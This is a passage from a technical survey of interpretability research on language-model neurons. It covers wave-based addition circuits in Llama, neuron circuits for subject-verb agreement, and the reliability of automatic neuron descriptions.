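Many of the rules refer to the result, so they describe when a neuron fires but not how the model does the arithmetic. A neuron that fires on 226 − 68 because the result ends in 8 must already have some information about that last digit in its input. Some of these neurons may only pass on an answer that earlier layers have computed. Of the 16 randomly chosen labelled neurons that Nikankin and colleagues print, all seven from layers 29 to 31 have a rule about the result, while three of the four from layer 16 have rules only about the operands. The sample is small, but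 this pattern is what one would expect if the model calculates first and then converts the result into a token.

A more serious problem is that the labelling method can't distinguish a separate rule from one part of a coordinated calculation. A ReLU neuron could, for example, follow a wave in the sum $a+b$ with a period of 10, peak at sums ending in 8, and promote answers along the same wave. It would help most on the tenth of additions whose sums end in 8, so its overlap with the rule "result ends in 8" would be 1. Nine more neurons with peaks at the other digits would get nine more rules, and the list would look like a bag of heuristics even if all ten neurons were computing one wave together.

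The same labeling would also reduce the neurons of the modular addition networks to simple rules. If both waves have a period of 5 and peak at 2, the pre-activation $\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi)$ is highest when both operands leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues describe neuron 1463 in layer 17 of Llama3-8B with exactly these two remainders. Their labels don't show whether the neuron follows such waves or responds only to operands with those remainders.

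There is evidence that neurons coordinate to do addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted waves and straight lines to the pre-activations of GPT-J's most important neurons, about 1% of the total. When they replaced the real values with the fitted ones and set all other neurons to their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work as a group to add numbers using waves. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but never replaced their activations with what the rules predict, so their experiments don't show how much of the model's performance the rules would preserve.

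The neurons could also be organised by digit place. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activations distinguish between additions in one digit place, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. When they copied the activations of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, the model tended towards 573, which combines the hundreds and tens of 578 with the units of 773. Across 200 pairs, the model gave the predicted mixed answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

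Baeumel and colleagues suspect that many of the heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. For example, one of the units neurons responds to even results, and one of the hundreds neurons responds to results from 900 to 999. They call this comparison preliminary. On average, a circuit for one digit place takes up about 60% of a layer's neurons, so copying it is a much less precise intervention than patching a few neurons. The circuits also don't handle carrying. When the new units digits should have carried a 1 into the tens, the model mostly changed the units and left the tens alone. If the model does use separate mechanisms for each digit and handles carrying elsewhere, it has a fairly organized way to add.

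Nikankin and colleagues answer some of this. They knew of earlier evidence for waves and think many other features contribute too. They acknowledge that they defined the rule types by what people can recognize. They also say that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separate digits.

Their case is stronger for multiplication and division. The ten numbers that neuron 9988 promotes most are all multiples of 13, which have no natural role in a calculation with decimal digits or with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10. For division, neuron 9306 in layer 24 is labeled "result is 1, 2, 7 or 8", and it's hard to see what organized procedure would need that. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for numbers also did worse on these operations. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, it preserved less of the information GPT-J uses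 than a generic summary with the same number of dimensions did.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of prompts that compare measurements, points out that a model can use both rules of thumb and exact calculation. The evidence suggests that Llama 3 uses some organized calculation to add, but a loose collection of rules is still a reasonable description of how it multiplies and divides.

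## The 28 neurons with which Llama 3.1 adds numbers, months and hours

The most detailed evidence for organized addition in a Llama model comes from Feucht and colleagues. In May 2026 they reported that 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B do much of the adding, and that the model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. They found the layer, worked out what it computes, and then identified the neurons, much as Nanda and colleagues had done in a far smaller network.

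### How the model gets months wrong

A typical prompt was "What month is six months after August?" The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't answer by moving six places round a circle of months, although earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in one. The table compares answers that fall within the cycle, as in "three months after June", with answers that run past its end, as in "three months after November".

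| Task | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past its end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair because the offsets went up to two full cycles, so the prompts in the second column have larger numbers on average. Still, a model that simply moved round a circle should not do so much worse after December, because the step from December to January would be like any other.

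### Finding the layer

Feucht and colleagues began by patching the whole residual stream at one token position at a time. The offset ("six") reaches the last position at about layer 15, and the answer appears there around layer 18. By then the vector at the last position also holds the starting month, so patching all of it can't separate the two inputs.

They therefore used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small part of the vector that holds one quantity. To find the starting month, it works as follows:

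1. Take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. Work out the answer to the first prompt if only its starting month changed. Two months after October is December.
3. Run the first prompt, but replace part of its residual stream vector $x_1$ with the corresponding part of the second prompt's vector $x_2$:

$$x = x_1 + R\,(R^T x_2 - R^T x_1)$$

4. Adjust $R$, leaving the model's own weights alone, until the model answers "December". Repeat this over many pairs of prompts.

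The matrix $R$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, so $R^T x$ gives $k$ coordinates of the vector $x$, and patching them leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. The best $k$ was 8 for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers trained each $R$ on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer when patched at layer 18.

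| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after the layer 18 MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. This suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs.

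A search that trains a subspace might find one that changes the output but that the model doesn't normally use. That is less likely here, because an equally powerful search for the starting month fails one step later. The evidence is weaker for plain sums, where the search never separated the two numbers well.

### Fourteen on the way from August to February

To test whether the layer does the same thing in each task, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks, using the answer subspaces of both. When they copied the layer 18 result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the second month, because 14 − 12 = 2. For months, patching produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers correctly without it.

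Patching in the other direction shows the number from which the model derives a month. A patch from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum makes the model output 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. If both kinds of answer count, the patch produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though both stand for March.

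The method also works on questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the patches from such questions, the model output the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Many of its errors therefore seem to arise after the addition, when it has to convert the sum into the answer, such as 30 into June.

The results for weekdays are less consistent. The results of patching between tasks make sense if Monday counts as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

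The researchers also don't explain how the model converts a sum of 14 into February. At the last position, they could not reliably find a circle of months before layers 22 to 25, well after the addition, so the model may return to the circle only to produce its answer.

### Choosing neurons by where they write

A neuron in Llama's gated MLP layers has gate weights $g_i$ and up weights $u_i$ for its input and down weights $d_i$ for its output. Its activation is

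$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its output is close to 0 when its input $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can push the residual stream in either direction along $d_i$.

To select neurons, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's down weights lies in the answer subspace from the search:

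$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^T d_i \rVert}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

A neuron scores 1 if it writes only into the subspace and 0 if it writes nothing there. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{16/4096} \approx 0.06$ in the addition task. In that task, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons (0.2%) score above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by looking at the distribution of scores. When neurons are scored on the subspaces of the other tasks, 16 exceed the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these are among the 28.

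The threshold is far above chance but not very strict. A neuron that scores 0.4 has only 16% of the squared size of its down weights inside the subspace. The selection does not depend on what makes a neuron fire, so any pattern in when neurons fire is a separate finding.

The next table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set neurons in layer 18 to zero, with offsets of up to one cycle.

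| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The last column means that the other 14,308 neurons in this layer contribute little to these tasks. The 28 neurons may still depend on the other layers, which were left intact. Most of the extra mistakes on sums came when both numbers were large, so the threshold probably excludes some neurons with long periods.

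The results mostly held for reworded questions, except for one wording about the time of a flight. The model got 39% of these questions right when unchanged, 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% with only those neurons, so for that wording the rest of the layer clearly matters too.

### Six clusters with decimal periods

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation for every sum and found that the activations form waves. A wave's period $T$ is the number of steps before it repeats, so a neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

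Each neuron also writes at the same period at which it reads. To show this, the researchers trained linear formulas to read the cosine and sine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ from the residual stream. For each period $T$, the two formulas define a plane in which the sums lie on a circle, and each neuron's down weights line up best with the plane of its own period. Most neurons in the small addition networks also read and wrote at one frequency, but those frequencies varied between training runs. Llama's periods fit the decimal system.

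The periods also help explain the answer 114. Since 100 is a multiple of all six, 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. The model needs some other signal to tell them apart in an ordinary sum, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that this signal is missing from questions about months because the sums involved are always small.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already found such waves in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), that model's MLP layers estimated the size of the answer with long waves, while its attention layers used short waves for remainders. Llama seems to divide the work differently, since its layer 18 MLP has neurons for both. The findings can both be right because the models and their training differ.

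Kantamneni and Tegmark described how GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as a "generalized helix", a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix explained the last position less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suspected that gated neurons allow a different method of adding.

A wave alone is weak evidence of function. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model it examined, including older word-embedding methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear classifier did no better than guessing when it read a number's remainder after division by 10 from the LSTM's number vectors. With the transformer's vectors, it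 scored 85 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

For example, suppose a network stores each two-digit number as the sum of its digits. The last digit still contributes a full-strength wave of period 10, but it can't be recovered, because 3, 12, 21 and 30 are all stored as 3. Similarly, periodic firing alone doesn't show that a model depends on a neuron. In Llama, the ablations provide that evidence.

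### Adding 18 and 4 with arrows

One of the examples is "four hours after 18:00", for which the model has to compute 22. Each circle handles only the remainder after division by its period:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum | Direction on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |

Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane for a given period. The neuron's down weights set the arrow's direction, and its activation sets the length, with a negative activation reversing the direction. Feucht and colleagues drew these arrows from the model's real activations and found that the arrows in each cluster add up to one that points in roughly the right direction. A single neuron's arrow can point in a completely different direction.

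This picture explains why reversing the neurons does more harm than removing them. Changing the sign of every activation turns the total arrow in each plane by half a circle, so on the circle of period 10, an arrow that pointed to 2 points to 7. Accuracy on sums fell to 3% when the neurons were reversed and to 24% when they were removed.

Gated neurons have an advantage in computing the arrows because they multiply two weighted sums directly, so one factor can depend on the first number and the other on the second. In the toy networks, products of waves had to come mostly from ReLU, which also produced other waves that canceled only across many neurons.

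Some of the 28 neurons appear to do this. In the hours task, the gate of neuron 8887, which has a period of 5, responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up weights respond to offsets such as 6 and 11. Feucht and colleagues call such neurons "split". In "mixed" neurons, such as neuron 8409, the gate and the up weights each respond to both numbers.

An idealized cluster of split neurons shows what the multiplication can achieve. Take period 5 and ignore SiLU for the moment. The number 18 has the angle $s = 216°$ and 4 has the angle $t = 288°$. Four neurons can carry out the two identities for $\cos(s+t)$ and $\sin(s+t)$ from the Fourier multiplication algorithm:

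| Gate | Up | Product | Arrow (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos s$ | $\cos t$ | −0.25 | (−0.25, 0) |
| $\sin s$ | $\sin t$ | 0.56 | (−0.56, 0) |
| $\sin s$ | $\cos t$ | −0.18 | (0, −0.18) |
| $\cos s$ | $\sin t$ | 0.77 | (0, 0.77) |
| | | Total | (−0.81, 0.59) |

The second neuron's down weights point left and its product is positive, so its arrow points left too. The sum of the four arrows points to 144°, the position of 2, which is the correct remainder for 22, although none of the four points in that direction.

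SiLU distorts these products, but a second set of neurons can correct the distortion exactly. If a partner neuron has the same down weights and the opposite gate and up weights, the two activations add up to

$$\text{SiLU}(z)\,y + \text{SiLU}(-z)\,(-y) = zy$$

where $z$ and $y$ are the first neuron's gate and up sums. Eight gated neurons could therefore add perfectly on one circle.

Llama's method is probably less tidy. Its cluster of period 5 has six neurons, and Feucht and colleagues did not show that these neurons follow the identities. They counted 17 of the 28 neurons as split in the hours task, but their criterion, as stated, only requires the gate weights and the up weights each to favor one input clearly, so it would also include a neuron whose weights both favor the same input. In plain sums, every neuron was mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses the same identities,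 but they couldn't isolate the calculation either.

### Why the model needs a circle for even and odd

The circle of period 100 already distinguishes every number from 0 to 99, but like a single frequency in the small addition network, it barely separates the right answer from its closest rivals. Here the rivals are the neighboring numbers. If the right answer scores 1 on each circle, a neighbor scores:

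| Period | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a neighbor | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

With equal weights, the right answer leads its neighbors by 2.94, of which the circle of period 2 contributes 2.00.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by removing only the two neurons with period 2. Neuron 10297 fires when an even and an odd number are added, and neuron 1712 fires when both numbers are even. Their down weights are nearly the same, but neuron 1712 always has a negative activation, so they write in opposite directions. Without them, the model gave less probability to the correct month and more to the months on either side.

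Results from GPT-J support this explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to its number representations, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and used positions on that line to add. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

Using waves to add should also make errors of 10 common, because an answer that is off by 10 scores perfectly on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and still scores 0.81 on the circle of period 100. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The answers that were 10 too low did not come disproportionately from sums that require carrying, which counts against the explanation that the model failed to carry a digit.

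### Steering the sum

If the model reads its answer from the circles, changing the position on them should change the answer. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Feucht and colleagues moved the residual stream at layer 18 to the position of 6 on each circle and expected the model to answer "June". On average, this intervention shifted probability to the intended answer in all four tasks.

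The method worked only when the circles were also enlarged to ten times their normal size. That change puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so the result is weaker evidence about normal operation than the patching results, which used activations from real prompts. The method's success also varied between prompts. It worked well for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

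Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges this, calling its story "compelling, but incomplete". It suggests that the circles at layer 18 may not be enough to override what later layers do. Those layers may also use information about the original numbers, which the intervention leaves in place.

### Waves or separate rules

Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons in Llama3-8B, a close relative of this model, but their labels can't show whether a neuron implements a separate rule or part of a wave. The two accounts may therefore describe the same thing for many addition neurons.

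The counts in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* are compatible with this. Among neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition in all three formats, 61% of the labels for plain equations concern the digits of the result or its remainder. Periodic neurons would get such labels. But the counts group all divisors together, and a neuron that responds to remainders after division by 7 or 13 would not fit decimal waves. Sorting the labels by divisor would be an easy first check.

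The accounts may also describe different stages of the calculation. Feucht and colleagues examined neurons in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues covered layers 16 to 31. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs 14 to 18 mostly turn the waves of $a$ and $b$ into waves of $a+b$, and that MLPs 19 to 27 mostly turn those into an answer. If Llama works similarly, a neuron near the output could read several circles at once and respond much more narrowly than any single wave. Neuron 2919 in layer 31 of Llama3-8B may be an example. It promotes 63, 163, 263 and 363, and its labels include "tens digit of result is 6". Such a neuron may be better described as a "rule", even if its input consists of waves.

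The different neuron counts are also compatible. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 neurons because they replaced the others in 16 layers at once, while Feucht and colleagues changed only one layer.

The accounts conflict over how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated rules, each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely. According to Feucht and colleagues, the neurons in a cluster jointly represent one remainder, and a neuron may favour a wrong answer as long as the neurons' combined effect favours the right one. This is also why the two teams disagree about whether the model has a general method for adding.

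The existing ablations can't show which account is right, because both predict that accuracy falls when important neurons are removed. The reuse of neurons across tasks can't show this either, because researchers have found it for neurons with rule labels as well as for the 28 neurons.

A better test would use the shape of the activations. Suppose a neuron responds most to sums ending in 8. If its activations follow a pure wave of period 10, the response should be 81% of the peak for sums ending in 7 or 9, 31% for those ending in 6 or 0, and equally strong but in the opposite direction for those ending in 3. If they follow a strict rule, the response should be equally low for every ending except 8. Researchers could fit both formulas to each neuron, replace the real activations with the fitted values, and compare the model's accuracy on sums they hadn't used for fitting.

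They would have to replace a whole cluster at once, since individual neurons can carry unwanted waves that cancel only when the neurons' outputs are added together. Kantamneni and Tegmark have already tried the wave half of this test on GPT-J's pre-activations, with fairly good results. In Llama, waves would probably work better at layer 18, and rules might well work better in the last few layers. Multiplication and division would need separate tests, because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition and left out even subtraction questions such as "what month is four months before July?"

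## Tracing grammatical agreement through the neurons of a language model

Feucht and colleagues knew what to look for in Llama's 28 addition neurons, because the activation of a neuron that helps to add should follow some function of the sum. To continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", a model must register that the subject is plural, but no similar function predicts how strongly any neuron should respond to "secretaries". Researchers therefore have to find the neurons through their effect on the verb and then work out from text what activates them. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, and their results challenge a common belief that neurons are the wrong units to study.

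### More features than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "plural noun" or "written in French". The layer can store the extra features by representing each one as its own direction across several neurons.

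Two neurons, for example, can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure how far the activations point in each direction. If only A is present, the layer gets 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it can identify A. If A and B are both present, it gets only 0.5 for each, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

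Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a vector $x$ from the model and computes a longer list of feature activations

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

from which it then tries to rebuild $x$. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. In the example above, it should find one feature for each direction. The transcoders in the GPT-2 year study are close relatives.

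In 2023 and 2024 sparse autoencoders became the dominant way to split up a model's internal vectors, and most circuit studies used them or similar methods, or analyzed only whole layers and attention heads. That consensus has since weakened. Arora and colleagues point out that in work from 2025, supervised methods often did better than autoencoders. Autoencoders also have to be trained for each model, they leave an error that no one can interpret, and their features can themselves be polysemantic.

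### The agreement task

The task uses pairs of sentence openings that differ in the number of the subject:

| Opening | Verb | Changed opening | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

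In the last pair, the noun next to the verb is "cars" both times, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second sentence wrong. For each of the four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured the model's preference $m$ as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

They tested a circuit for faithfulness and completeness. They measured faithfulness much as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, but with $m$ as the score. For completeness, they replaced the neurons inside the circuit with their averages, instead of those outside it. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 0.2 with only the circuit's neurons averaged, the completeness is 0.05. Despite the name, the best completeness score is 0, which means that the neurons outside the circuit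 can't produce the preference on their own.

### Scoring every neuron in one pass

Patching every neuron separately at each of the six token positions in the opening about the secretaries, counting a marker at the start, would take some 2.75 million runs. Arora and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead. A gradient gives the change in $m$ per small change in a neuron's activation, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. A neuron's score is

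$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is its activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the changed one. A neuron scores high if its activation depends on the subject's number and also affects the verb. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest average scores.

The weakness of this method is that a gradient describes small changes, while the actual change may be large. Integrated gradients, the standard remedy, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations, and here it took ten backward passes. The researchers got better results with RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats parts of the network as constants during the backward pass:

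- In SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1, it holds the factor fixed. For $z = 1$ the output is 0.73. The ordinary gradient times the input gives 0.93, which is too much, while the version with a fixed factor gives exactly 0.73.
- It also fixes the attention pattern and the rescaling of the residual stream.
- Where a gated neuron multiplies two sums, it halves the gradient. If the sums are 2 and 3, each gets credit for the whole product of 6, or 12 in total, and halving brings this back to 6.

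These changes affect only the scores. For the faithfulness and completeness tests, the researchers ran the original model.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. A neuron at two positions counts as two units, so the number of different neurons is somewhat lower. For the sentence about the secretaries, 200 units would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the total.

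Arora and colleagues compared neurons with a published set of autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits to work equally well, but RelP closed this gap. The comparison probably favored the autoencoders, because a circuit could include an autoencoder's leftover error as a single unit. Two models from Google's Gemma 2 family gave similar results, and in the smaller one, quadrupling the number of autoencoder features made little difference.

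Much of the autoencoders' earlier advantage came from comparing them with the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which previous studies had used as "neurons". These coordinates are axes of the residual stream, where the nonlinear function doesn't act. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

### What the neurons respond to

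The researchers also examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences like the one about the secretaries. The neurons already had automatic labels from Choi and colleagues, who produced each label by having language models write 20 candidate descriptions and keeping the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Each neuron has two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative, because gated neurons can have both. The table compares some of these labels with what Arora and colleagues concluded from the passages that activate the neurons most.

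| Layer and neuron | Position | Score | Automatic label | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 4140 | secretaries | 0.112 | Positive: words for qualities or categories | Positive on plural nouns in several languages |
| 19, 12056 | secretaries | 0.151 | Negative: direct references to objects or concepts | Negative on plural subjects in English |
| 30, 13476 | cars | 0.268 | Positive: names of scholars | Positive at the end of joined phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" |
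| 30, 11158 | cars | 0.516 | Positive: "it" and "may" | Positive on English "it", negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns |

The neurons' positions suggest that different layers play different roles. At the subject, the five highest-scoring neurons are in layers 17 to 23, and the researchers found that the middle-layer neurons there generally encode the noun's number (singular or plural). At the last word before the verb, the top five are all in layers 29 to 31, where neurons encode the number of the upcoming verb.

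The label "names of scholars" shows that a description can fit a neuron's examples but miss its function. Scholars' names joined by "and" are common in citations, but they also form plural subjects, which take plural verbs. The researchers could see that this was what mattered because they already knew which task the neuron served; otherwise, the label would have seemed adequate.

### What a small circuit leaves open

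The result removes one argument against using neurons as the units of a circuit, that the circuit would be impractically large, but it doesn't refute superposition. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. It may do other things in text unrelated to agreement. The test sentences follow four simple templates, and a polysemantic neuron can still belong to a small circuit if only one of its meanings comes up in them.

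A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive one still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Some neurons may also be hard to label because they mainly cancel unwanted output from others, as in the modular addition networks.

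In their other main example, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

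Neuron 8079 in layer 23 was enough on its own to switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that single neurons can matter, but the 23 neurons are a favorable selection and make up less than a tenth of those the method found.

### Examples that mislead

The readings in the table rest partly on top-activating examples, the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how far one can trust such examples in BERT, an older language model from Google. The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 differed by source. Those from Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

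To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether the set was random. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
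| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Random sentences seldom had a pattern, so the patterns were real. But neurons produced them no more often than random directions did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a natural unit. The patterns also depended on the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be neighbors, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything.

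Some patterns held across collections and were not illusions. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether each word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, the same kind of unit with which Arora and colleagues found circuits 100 times too large. The hidden units of an MLP layer may well do better when compared with random directions, but results for them also depend on the choice of text.

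### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

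The test used sentences that fit each neuron's description and sentences on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the sentences on which they fired matched the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence that began with "Thursday".

The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were calculated from ten text samples per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about 2001, but five random samples will almost never contain that year, so the score can be perfect. Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher scores were not more accurate on the new sentences.

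Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the concepts named in the descriptions. They grouped neurons by topic, such as numbers or verbs, and chose tasks that depend on the topic, such as continuing "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". They copied the chosen neurons' activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose measured activations followed the relevant words did far better. In the first layer, the best 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

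The test is somewhat harsh, because a neuron could respond to verbs without carrying information about tense. The results are also from 2023, when Huang and colleagues could find no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's answer. Neuron 8079 in Llama is now an example of a neuron that has this effect. Arora and colleagues avoided the main problem because they selected neurons by their effect and only then read the descriptions. A wrong description can still mislead a reader about what a neuron does, but it can't affect which neurons were included in the circuit.

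### Reading the weights as words

Describing neurons from their weights is one way to depend less on the choice of text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) apply the logit lens to a neuron's weights to get a number for each word. For a polysemantic neuron, these numbers mix several topics, so the researchers look for directions close to the neuron's own that single out only a few words.

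They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from all the rest:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{average of }(z_i - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $z_i$ is the number for word $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the list. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A list of 1,000 words in which ten have the value 1 and the others 0 has a kurtosis of 98. The method, called ROTATE, works as follows:

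1. Start from the neuron's weight vector and turn it to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving away from the original direction.
2. Save the result as one "vocabulary channel".
3. Hide the words that stand out in this channel, so that the next search has to find others.
4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

To check the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one at a time from a neuron's output weights and had the model put what remained into words. The removed channel's words appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common. On the input side, they used Huang and colleagues' test, writing new sentences from each channel's description. Between 46% and 71% of the channels activated their neuron more strongly on matching sentences than on others, depending on the model and layer. The figure was 33% to 49% for directions taken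 from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for chance.

A single description per neuron, made by combining the channels, also beat the labels by Choi and colleagues, the same kind that Arora and colleagues used. With a language model as judge, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons on inputs that activate a neuron moderately. The labels are based on the strongest activations, so they would likely be weaker on these inputs. ROTATE still depends partly on text, because the researchers used both words and example passages to describe the channels. Its success supports both sides of the argument about units, because a single neuron often has many meanings, but researchers can separate them by starting from the neuron.

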